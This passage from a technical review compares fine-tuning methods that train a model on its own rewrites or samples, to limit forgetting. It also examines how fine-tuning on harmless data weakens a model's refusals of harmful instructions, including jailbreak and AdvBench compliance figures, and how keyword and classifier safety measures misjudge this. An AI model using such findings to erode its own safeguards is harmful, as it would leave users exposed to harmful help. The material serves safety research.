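The printed examples show that the rewrites differ from the originals in more than style, so the shares in the table can't be read as the part of the damage due to style. When the prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithm, the original Alpaca answer gives three names in one sentence, while Llama's rewrite is a numbered list with several sentences of explanation under each name. The rewrite of a LIMA answer about slicing Python lists introduces mistakes, including the claim that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. In a Dolly example that sorts places into countries, states and cities, however, the rewrite preserves the content, including the original's error of calling Tennessee a city.

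In the OpenFunctions example, the rewrite keeps the original function call unchanged and adds a paragraph explaining it, so any benefit must come from the explanation. Training on the bare function call plausibly teaches the model to stop as soon as it has produced an answer. If it does the same on a word problem, it skips the working and gets the problem wrong. The rewrite trains it to continue with an explanation. If most of the rewrites look like this one, the 7.6 points that rewriting preserved on GSM8K are due at least as much to length and detail as to familiar phrasing.

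For GSM8K the bias probably runs the other way. The fallback left some human solutions in the training set, and any harm from their unfamiliar phrasing would remain, so 32 per cent may understate what a complete rewrite could achieve. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the low figure. The model saw about 37,000 examples in five passes through all of GSM8K, compared with 4,000 for Alpaca, but it also saw 40,000 in the OpenHermes run, where rewriting removed 95 per cent of the loss. Some of the harm may come from the mathematics itself, which a rewrite keeps.

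Yang and colleagues also varied the mix ratio, the proportion of rewritten answers, from 0 (all original) to 1 (all rewritten). As the ratio rose, scores improved on GSM8K, a second arithmetic test, AdvBench and AlpacaEval, and the model's weights moved less. The trained model's replies also stayed closer to the original model's in wording and meaning. This pattern makes it unlikely that the main result is a fluke of one run, but it provides little evidence about the cause, because each swapped answer changes phrasing, length and detail together. The similarity measure is also partly circular because Yang and colleagues compared replies to AdvBench's harmful instructions, so a model that stops refusing will score as less similar for that reason alone.

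### What the scores respond to

The safe rates depend on keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe only if it contains a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". This makes the measure sensitive to style. A model that has learned to write like a mathematics workbook might decline in unusual words or respond to a harmful instruction with nonsense, and keyword matching would count both replies as unsafe. A model trained on its own rewrites is more likely to keep its usual refusal phrases, and replies containing them would count as safe.

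He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, give some idea of the size of the error. They trained the same Llama model on Alpaca and on Dolly, then scored its replies to the same 520 instructions using keywords and using GPT-3.5 as a judge. After Alpaca, 43.6 per cent of replies were unsafe by keywords and 34.6 per cent by GPT-3.5's judgement. After Dolly, the figures were 60.7 and 44.8 per cent. The judge's figures include only replies with the worst rating, so part of the gap consists of milder harm. Both methods show a loss of safety, but keywords make it look larger. Qi and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo after Alpaca (44.6 against 31.8 per cent). In one case where the two methods disagreed, the instruction asked for a scientific article linking vaccines to autism, and the model wrote an article concluding that there is no link.

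A judge model can make the same kind of mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. The model then gave one-letter replies to harmful instructions too, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of them unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent, even though a one-letter reply gives no useful help with causing harm. Results also depend on the choice of test, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer after training on GSM8K on one set of harmful instructions and less safe on another.

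Random variation between training runs is another source of error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from about 73 to 82 per cent. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their smaller differences, such as the 5-point gain on AdvBench without jailbreaks from rewriting GSM8K, are weak evidence. The gains of 33 and 46 points under jailbreaks for Alpaca and Dolly are too large for this variation to explain.

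The win rate needs even more caution. It fell by 43 points after training on the original GSM8K answers, but the model's scores on tool use and programming each fell by less than two points, and its scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge changed little. Most likely the model kept its abilities but learned the terse style of the GSM8K solutions, and GPT-4 rated fuller replies higher. Terse replies are still worse for a user who wants an explanation.

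The win rate can also rise while abilities fall. Training on the original MagiCoder answers raised it from 66.0 to 76.5 but nearly eliminated the model's ability to use tools. Training on the original tool-use answers raised Llama 3's win rate from 75.3 to 79.8, while its mathematics, programming and safety scores all dropped. So when rewriting removes 102 per cent of the damage to the win rate, the safest conclusion is that the model kept its original writing style.

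### Why harmless answers weaken refusals

One proposed mechanism fits the idea that unfamiliar phrasing is to blame. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the size of the training correction at each token while Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to write summaries and database queries, and found considerably larger corrections at the start of the answer. A chat model assigns high probability to its usual opening phrases, so an answer that goes straight to the point produces a large correction, as "four" did in the invented example. Refusals also depend on the opening tokens, so these corrections may disturb them. Rewriting should reduce this effect, because Llama's rewrites tend to start with its usual phrases, such as "Here is the response:".

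He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples that most damage a model's safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar each one's training update would be to the update from harmful examples, and found that the first ten tokens of an answer were the most informative. After training on the 100 top-ranked examples, the model complied fully with 66.5 per cent of harmful instructions, compared with 13.0 per cent after training on 100 random ones. Lists, bullet points and mathematics were common among the selected examples, and random mathematics problems did more harm than random general instructions. This could help explain why so much of the GSM8K loss remained after rewriting.

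The finding about lists is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results, because Llama rewrote plain Alpaca sentences as lists and training on the rewrites was safer. Perhaps lists do harm mainly when they open a reply, and Llama's lists follow an introductory sentence. A more recent search of this kind, *Follow the Gradient* (2026), names direct responses and failed tool calls as possible sources of damage. Responding directly is largely a matter of style, while a failed tool call is part of what happened in the exchange.

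Filtering out bad examples can only partly prevent fine-tuning from making a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models trained on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with their safety training still complied with more than 52 per cent of harmful requests. The choice of examples affects how much safety is lost, but ordinary drift during fine-tuning is enough to cause the loss.

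Fraser and colleagues come closest to testing whether familiar text prevents that drift. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions without seeing the reference answers, then trained it on its own answers. The model ended up far less harmful than when they trained it on the reference answers, and after one epoch on Dolly it was even slightly safer than before training. The questions, the number of examples and the training method were the same, so the answers must account for the difference. But answers written without the reference differ from it in content as well as style, so Fraser and colleagues attribute the damage to "the content and/or format" of the data.

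Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prevented much of the loss without changing the answers. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on the original GSM8K solutions with different prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. With Alpaca's plain template, compliance with AdvBench's harmful instructions rose from 0.2 to 10.8 per cent. With a chat template, which adds Llama 2's standard markers around a user's message, it stayed at about 0.2 or 0.3. On a harder set of 400 instructions, compliance rose from 16.3 to 57.5 per cent with the plain template and from 2.8 to 11.0 with the chat template. The templates that Yang and colleagues print lack the chat markers too, so an unfamiliar prompt may have caused some of the damage that rewriting repaired in their experiments.

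Training settings also matter. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) cut unsafe replies from 16 to about 5 per cent by tuning the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, though it too relied on keywords. A third option is to add refusals to the data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) mixed 150 carefully chosen refusals of harmful requests into 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, which cut the model's average harm score from 2.37 to 1.19 on a scale of 0 to 4. Adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

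## When the model cannot restate the answer: hard problems and new facts

Rewriting SDFT keeps the original answer whenever the model fails to restate it correctly. This happens mostly with hard problems and unfamiliar facts, because a model can usually restate an answer it has already partly learned. The model also has the most to learn from these examples. Four later methods handle them in different ways.

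### Solve it, retell it or keep the expert's text

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first have the model attempt each mathematics problem ten times without help. If any attempt reaches the right final answer, one correct attempt, chosen at random, becomes the training answer. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to solve the problem in its own way and not to copy. If these attempts also fail, the expert's solution remains the training answer.

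They applied the procedure to about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with step-by-step solutions.

| Source of training answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own solution | 28,752 (60%) | 26,947 (56%) |
| Model's retelling | 11,620 (24%) | 16,335 (34%) |
| Expert's text | 7,634 (16%) | 4,719 (10%) |

Even when shown the solution, Qwen failed to retell it for 40 per cent of the problems it could not solve alone, compared with 22 per cent for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen was worse at following the prompt because this version had no instruction training. If so, a failed retelling doesn't always mean the mathematics was too hard.

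Retelling also increased the text's familiarity to the model much less than solving did. On problems that Qwen solved alone, its own solutions had an average log-probability of −83, against −184 for the expert's. On problems where it could only retell the expert's solution, retelling raised the average from −281 to −259. These figures appear to be totals over whole answers, so they depend on length as well as familiarity. Without adjusting for length, the average was 55 per cent closer to zero for Qwen's own solutions than for the expert's, but only 8 per cent closer for its retellings. For Llama, the figures were 34 and 11 per cent.

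### The importance weight

Because some unfamiliar text remains, Zhao and colleagues also change the loss. They borrow importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from data drawn from another. Each data point gets a weight, its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For the token yₜ in an answer to x, the weight is:

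wₜ = P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_data(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the writers of the data would choose a token half the time and the model would choose it a tenth of the time, the weight is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. But nobody knows how likely a human writer was to choose each token, so Zhao and colleagues set the denominator to 1. The weight is then the model's probability for the token, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025).

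Training treats the weight as a constant, so the upward push on a token with probability p shrinks from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the earlier arithmetic example, the push on "four" falls from 0.98 to 0.02, while the push on "4" falls only from 0.10 to 0.09.

This is a loose approximation. At the start of training, the model being trained is the same one that wrote the unaided solutions, so the true weight of their tokens is close to 1. DFT gives low weight to any token that the model found unlikely, even one that it wrote. This is a softer version of the masking that Wu and colleagues used, and it also suppresses surprising content along with surprising style.

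Down-weighting improbable tokens helps a model refine what it already knows but hinders it from learning new material. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the ordinary loss with one that is essentially DFT. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, the DFT-like loss raised the average test score from 22.7 to 36.5. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.50, the two losses did equally well. On puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters, where it was about 0.01, the ordinary loss did better.

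### Results on five mathematics tests

Zhao and colleagues trained each model either on the expert solutions or on the mixture of its own answers, retold answers and expert answers, with and without the weight. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| Expert answers, ordinary loss | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| Mixture, ordinary loss | 30.3 | 19.1 |
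| Expert answers, weighted loss | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Mixture, weighted loss | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Training on expert answers with the ordinary loss made Llama worse at the subject being taught, and the mixture reversed this. In both models, the weight alone helped more than the mixture alone. Adding the mixture to the weight gained another 5.4 points for Qwen but only 1.5 for Llama.

They then separated the two kinds of rewriting, using Qwen and the weighted loss throughout.

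| Answers replaced | Math500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 31.9 | 32.3 | 6.7 | 43.4 | 36.6 |
| Only those the model solved | 67.9 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 10.2 | 50.9 | 38.8 |
| Only those it retold | 70.1 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 48.4 | 38.4 |
| Both | 70.4 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 14.6 | 54.2 | 42.0 |

The retellings helped almost as much as the model's own solutions, although there were fewer than half as many and the model assigned them only slightly higher probability than the expert text. Familiarity alone can't easily explain this, so the retellings may also help by spelling out steps that the experts skipped. About two thirds of the total gain comes from AIME and AMC, short competitions with only a few dozen problems, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results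 don't show whether the mixture reduces forgetting elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate per model, which also weakens their comparison between losses, because multiplying every token's loss by a number below 1 acts partly like lowering the learning rate. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each loss. DFT still beat ordinary SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 46.6 against 38.8 over ten tests. On the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DFT had no clear advantage in mathematics and scored lower on general reasoning (56.1 against 59.9).

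### Hinted Decoding

A retelling has to be correct, which pulls it towards the reference, and familiar, which pulls it towards what the model would have written unaided. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to settle this conflict token by token. They begin with a measure of whether a token looks like the model's own choice. For a token with probability p, at a point where the model's distribution has entropy H, the measure is:

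φ = log p + H

H is the average of −log p over tokens the model samples, so φ averages zero over those tokens. For tokens from another source, the average is usually negative. The entropy term distinguishes an unusual token from a position where the next token is hard to predict. In the arithmetic example, φ for "four" is about −3.5 when the model assigns most of the probability to "4", but exactly 0 when it assigns equal probability to fifty replies.

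Zhang and colleagues call their mathematical framework Distribution Discriminant Theory. Its main theorem covers measures that add to log p some quantity computed from the model's distribution. Among these, φ has the highest signal-to-noise ratio for distinguishing the model's tokens from foreign ones, because it cancels the variation in how hard different positions are to predict. When they applied φ to real answers, most tokens in foreign answers had ordinary values, and a few strongly negative ones distinguished the text from the model's own.

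Hinted Decoding, their rewriting method, runs the same model on two prompts at once. One prompt contains the problem and the reference answer, and the model first writes an analysis of that answer, so that remarks such as "the provided answer" stay out of the solution. The other prompt contains only the problem. At each step the method combines the two next-token distributions:

log P_mix = (1 − λ) log P_hint + λ log P_own + constant

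The weight λ is β times the entropy of the hinted distribution (scaled to between 0 and 1), capped at 1. When the hinted distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token, as it might for a key number in the answer, λ is near 0 and the hint largely determines the token. The model's distribution without the hint gets more weight when the probability is spread over several tokens, perhaps "Thus" and "So". The developer sets β, and β = 0 gives ordinary rewriting with the answer shown to the model.

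The hint stops when the final answer begins. Otherwise the model could reason to a wrong result and then copy the right answer from the hint. With the hint gone, wrong reasoning normally leads to a wrong final answer, which a filter can catch.

One of their examples asks for the sum of the squares of the solutions to |x² − x + 1/2023| = 1/2023. The reference solution uses the sum and product of the two harder roots without computing either root. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working alone, computed both roots with the quadratic formula, squared them and made a mistake in the last step, getting 2. With Hinted Decoding, it kept its usual headings and computed the roots again, but then took the reference's approach, using the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, and got the correct answer, 4042/2023. The average φ was −0.25 for the reference, 0.04 for the wrong solution and 0.03 for the hinted one.

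A correct result does not guarantee sound reasoning. In another of their examples, about a volleyball tournament, the reference skips most of the algebra. The hinted version includes the algebra and reaches the reference answer, but along the way it miscounts the matches that European teams won against one another.

Zhang and colleagues also varied β on problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in eight attempts.

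| Setting | Correct final answers | Average φ |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 100% | −0.113 |
| β = 1 | 91.7% | −0.064 |
| β = 3 | 95.8% | −0.058 |
| β = 5 | 70.8% | −0.016 |
| β = 10 | 54.2% | 0.048 |
| No hint, temperature 0.3 | 0% | 0.052 |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 problems, but the pattern is still clear. When the model cannot solve a problem, text that looks fully like its own is wrong about half the time.

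The main experiment in *Towards On-Policy SFT* used problems from the DeepMath dataset. The model attempted each problem once, and only the problems it failed went through Hinted Decoding. On three competition tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 33.5 before training, 30.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 35.1 with ordinary rewriting of the failures and 36.6 with Hinted Decoding. Its general reasoning score was 61.8 before training and 59.9, 60.3 and 60.3 after the same three runs. Hinted Decoding therefore taught more mathematics than ordinary rewriting but did not further reduce forgetting. The size of the benefit is in doubt, because a more detailed table in the paper gives different figures for this model, with a gain of only half a point over the untrained model. The paper's conference abstract describes the results as "on par with" several reinforcement-learning methods that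 train on a fixed set of answers.

### A new fact in three wordings

Given a hint, the model can often work out most of the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact this way. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model that Mara Velden, an invented scientist, was born in Dunmore. The model has never encountered her name and assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible birthplaces. The table uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token.

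| Answer | Token probabilities (invented) | Loss | Perplexity | Push on "Dunmore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Birthplace: Dunmore" | 0.01, 0.90, 0.001 | 11.62 | 48 | 0.999 |
| "She was born in Dunmore" | 0.50, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.001 | 7.75 | 4.7 | 0.999 |
| The same, followed by 20 predictable words | as above, then 0.95 each | 8.78 | 1.4 | 0.999 |

The familiar wording removes a third of the loss, and the padding brings perplexity close to its minimum, but the push on the town's name never changes. The loss splits exactly into two parts:

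−log P(answer | x) = −log P(claim | x) − log P(wording | claim, x)

The probability of the claim is the total probability of all answers that make it. Here it is 0.001, so the first term is 6.91 and any wording has at least that much loss. Rewriting can reduce the second term, which is 4.71 for the first answer and 0.85 for the second, but it cannot reduce the first term without changing what the answer claims. The same is true for a hard problem, where the claim includes the step the model would not have found.

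Rewriting can, however, spread the surprise over several words. An answer could mention a fishing port, then a region, then the town. Each word is less surprising than the bare name would have been, but the losses still add up to at least 6.91.

Spreading the surprise over several words may help a model learn a new fact without misapplying it. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, and checked whether a keyword from the text then appeared where it didn't belong. After learning a text that linked the colour vermilion to joy, a model also used "vermilion" for polluted water and human skin. Such misuse happened mainly when the keyword's probability before training was below about 0.001. Two techniques reduced the effect by 50 to 95 per cent while still letting the models learn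 the texts. One was a "stepping-stone" rewording, which leads up to the surprising word through less surprising ones, and the other discarded the largest parameter changes.

Zhang and colleagues' measure, φ, also depends on whether a new fact replaces an old belief. With 1,000 equally likely towns, the entropy is 6.91 and φ for "Dunmore" is 0, so the name does not count as foreign. If the model had put a probability of 0.90 on another town and still 0.001 on Dunmore, φ would be −6.1. DFT would multiply the loss by 0.001 in both cases, so the model would learn almost nothing.

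### Mixing two versions of the model

*MIXSD* (2026) introduces MixSD, a method for facts that a model lacks. Like Hinted Decoding, it runs the model with and without the answer in view, but it chooses at random which version supplies each token. It picks the version without the answer with probability λ. Both versions then continue from the same text. A rule-based check rejects wrong results and allows up to ten retries.

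The main test used a made-up world of people, places and organisations, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The original answers were short. Each cell below gives the percentage of trained facts recalled, then the average score on five general tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Training answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
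| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Original | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

At λ = 0, the model writes every token with the answer in view, which is self-rewriting alone. This prevented most of the forgetting in the two larger models but made the smallest one worse than training on the original answers did. At λ = 0.5, the largest model learned nearly all the facts and lost nothing on the general tests. At λ = 0.7, it learned only 73 per cent of the facts.

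The MixSD answers still contained surprising tokens. In the original answers, Qwen3-8B gave 1,027 tokens a probability below about 0.0003, and they made up 42 per cent of the text. At λ = 0.3, 959 such tokens remained, but they made up only 5 per cent of a text about seven times as long. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the number rose from 572 to 1,492. MixSD therefore works much like the third row of the Dunmore table, surrounding an improbable name with predictable words.

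After training on the original answers, Qwen3-1.7B responded to 60 per cent of MMLU questions with a bare answer in the style of the training data. For 73 per cent of programming problems, it gave a short boxed answer instead of code. Training on bare answers had taught the model to skip its reasoning, as training on bare function calls may have taught Llama 2, so much of MixSD's advantage could come from its longer answers. When Qwen3-1.7B learned a larger version of the made-up world, about half of its wrong MMLU answers contained names from that world.

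The trade-off was harsher on real facts. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 factual questions, of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct could answer 3.4 per cent before training. Training for one pass over the original answers raised this to 18.8 per cent but cut the general average from 82.6 to 26.6. With λ at 0.3, the average fell only to 76.2, but the model could answer only 10.5 per cent of the questions. It gained less than half as much on SimpleQA, so the smaller drop in the general average may partly reflect weaker learning.

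*MIXSD* also reports an experiment on replacing facts the models had already learned. Ordinary SFT did somewhat more damage there than on the made-up world. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's general average was 35.3 after training on the replacement facts, compared with 43.2 after training on the made-up world. The datasets differ in other ways, but φ and the work on confident conflicts by Diao and colleagues would both predict more damage from replacing known facts.

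### A filter for meaning

*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions on business, law, science, culture and general web topics. These questions have no final answer to compare, so there must be another way to check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

The model first rewrites the original answer with that answer in view, as in rewriting SDFT. A sentence encoder, a separate model that represents a text as a list of numbers, then converts both versions into vectors a and b. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between them:

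s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. If s is below 0.8, the original answer stays. Otherwise a model from the Qwen3 family receives both versions and fuses them. Several judge models score the fused answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the original, and an average of at least 0.8 is enough to accept it. If the average is lower, the fusion model tries again, and after several rounds the highest-scoring version is used.

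Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are overall, so it can miss a small edit that changes or reverses a claim. A rewrite that turned "Tenants must give 30 days' notice" into "Tenants must give 13 days' notice" would probably pass the filter, and one that dropped a "not" might too. The filter can also reject a faithful rewrite that expands a one-word answer into a paragraph. The judges should catch some contradictions, but they are instructed not to deduct points for extra information that fits the question and the original. They have only the original to check against, so plausible inventions and errors already in the original can pass.

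Fusion also changes what the method tests, because the fused answers are no longer in the student's own words. They come from a Qwen model, while the students were SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-instruct. The fused answers may be clearer or more complete than the student's rewrites.

Rewriting without these additions achieved little in these experiments. SmolLM3 scored 68.0 on MS-Bench, a test of general question answering, before training. Averaged over the five domains, it scored 61.5 after ordinary SFT and 60.3 after rewriting SDFT. Language models wrote the original answers, so there may have been little unfamiliar style to remove. Training SmolLM3 on fused answers raised its MS-Bench score by 2.0 to 3.5 points over ordinary SFT in the three domains where Li and colleagues tested this separately. Domain accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but each gain is probably a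 single question, since the scores are consistent with test sets of roughly 60 to 120 questions.

The full method adds a second stage, in which the original model is given the fused answer and guides the student on text the student generates during training. The full method brought SmolLM3's average to 66.8 on MS-Bench and raised its domain accuracy from 12.8 to 17.2. Most of the gain in domain accuracy came from the second stage.

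Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 by testing five values on the culture questions. Accuracy was 13.3 per cent with no filter, 19.7 at 0.8 and 13.1 at 1.0, where almost no rewrite can pass. The gain at 0.8 is only about four questions, so it is not strong evidence for the filter. The result at 1.0 also matches ordinary SFT exactly on accuracy and MS-Bench, which would be surprising if the second stage had been active in that run.

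### How filtering favours easy items

When a rewrite fails, a developer can discard the example or keep the original answer. Discarding makes the dataset easier. If Zhao and colleagues had discarded the 7,634 problems that Qwen could neither solve nor retell, the share of problems in the dataset that Qwen could already solve would have risen from 60 to 71 per cent. Those 7,634 were also the problems whose expert solutions had the lowest probability. Ren and colleagues lost about three quarters of their algebra problems by discarding failures, and MixSD drops SimpleQA facts that still fail after ten retries.

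This bias can make rewriting seem to prevent more forgetting than it does. A model trained on the surviving examples sees less unfamiliar content as well as less unfamiliar style, and either could reduce forgetting. A fair comparison would train another copy of the model on the original answers to the same surviving examples, as Ren and colleagues did for algebra, and would also test what each copy had learned about the discarded examples.

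Retries also bias the data toward answers that are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 25 per cent chance of being right on one try and a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten. A model that is retelling a given answer hardly needs to guess, because the correct result is in the prompt and the model can attach it to reasoning that doesn't support it.

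Keeping the original answers keeps the hard problems in the training data but ties style to difficulty. In Qwen's mixture, the expert's phrasing remains only on the hardest 16 per cent of problems, so the model could learn to imitate that phrasing, including any skipped steps, specifically when a problem looks hard. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this. Comparing the trained model's wording on easy and hard problems would be one way to do so.

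## Training on the model's own samples, and the effect of a lower learning rate

A rewritten dataset records the model's phrasing before training. As training changes the model, the rewrites gradually stop matching how it writes. If familiar phrasing prevents forgetting, a fixed set of rewrites should still give most of the benefit. But if the model has to train on what it would write now, the developer must keep drawing fresh samples. Rewriting may instead help only because it makes the updates smaller, in which case a lower learning rate on the original answers might work just as well.

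### The model's own correct answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For each task, they compared SFT on answers by Llama 3.3 70B, SFT on the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. They sampled the model's own answers before training, five per prompt, without showing it a reference answer. They kept only correct answers in both SFT datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt during training, a program checks the answer, and the update makes correct answers more likely. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

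The table gives the average number of points lost on tasks outside the training data, for the two smallest models.

| Model and trained task | 70B model's answers | Own earlier answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
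| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Averaged over the six rows, the loss was about 21 points after training on the 70B model's answers, 17 after training on the model's own answers, and half a point after reinforcement learning. Using the model's own answers therefore removed, by itself, a little under a fifth of the forgetting, and in three of the six rows it made forgetting worse. It helped most on IFEval, where it removed half to three quarters of the loss. But the model also learned IFEval less well from its own answers than from the 70B model's, which may explain some of that difference.

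These answers were not rewrites, and keeping only the correct ones tilted the data towards easy prompts, each of which could supply up to five answers. The 70B model also belongs to the same family as the Llama students, so its phrasing may have been fairly close to theirs. The comparison could therefore understate the benefit of self-rewriting for human-written answers.

Fresh samples made a much larger difference. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, again keeping only the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, this was at least as accurate as SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The model wrote both the fresh and the old samples, so authorship cannot explain the difference. As the model changes, its old samples may become slightly unlike what it would now write. Repeating them may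 also make the model memorize them, whereas new samples keep the variety of its ordinary writing.

Chen and colleagues tested two other differences between reinforcement learning and SFT. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except for Llama on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers with one another, learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little on most tasks. They concluded that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on the model's current samples.

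### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for why current samples help. A task usually has many correct solutions, and training on the model's own samples tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model, P₀, and the trained model, P, on prompts from the new task:

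KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(y | x) log [P₀(y | x) / P(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y and is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the original model answers "4" with probability 0.90 and "four" with probability 0.10. If training makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. If it swaps their probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. Both answers mean the same thing, but a change of wording increases the divergence just as a change of claim would. If forgetting depends on this divergence, training on a correct answer in unfamiliar words should cause more forgetting than training on the same answer in familiar words.

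The main test used a small image classifier, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal needed hundreds of training runs. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled "0", "4" or "8", for example. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

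Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same accuracy, but all the methods fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the classifier's weights explained only 34 to 58 per cent.

They then built "oracle" labels, which give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. This amounts to deleting the wrong labels from the original model's predictions and rescaling the rest. If the model gave 0.30 to "4", 0.20 to "8" and 0.50 to odd digits, the oracle would choose "4" 60 per cent of the time and "8" 40 per cent. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so fresh sampling is not essential if the training labels are close enough to the model's own predictions.

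This is also one of the cleaner tests of style. If parity is the substance of an answer and the choice among even digits is its style, every dataset had the same substance, and the familiar style caused less forgetting. However, a classifier with ten labels is very different from a language model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, science and tool use, the same relationship had an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their runs, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. In one case, when Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, its own answers caused slightly more forgetting than the 70B model's, even though they produced a divergence of 3.0 and the 70B model's produced 9.2.

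The oracle result also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' main comparison. Keeping a model's own correct answers and discarding the wrong ones is nearly the same as the oracle's method, and *RL's Razor* includes a proof that this filtering gives the nearest distribution with perfect accuracy. But Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points when it was trained this way on MMLU. This is probably because a few samples can represent a choice among ten labels but not the enormous number of ways to write an answer. SFT can make the sampled texts far more probable than equally natural ones outside the sample. The divergence in that run was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for reinforcement learning, so the model changed a lot even though it had written all the training text.

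*RL's Razor* also tests whether learning from mistakes explains reinforcement learning's advantage. On science questions, a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on correct fresh samples gave much the same trade-off as GRPO. SimPO, which used a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers, gave much the same trade-off as SFT.

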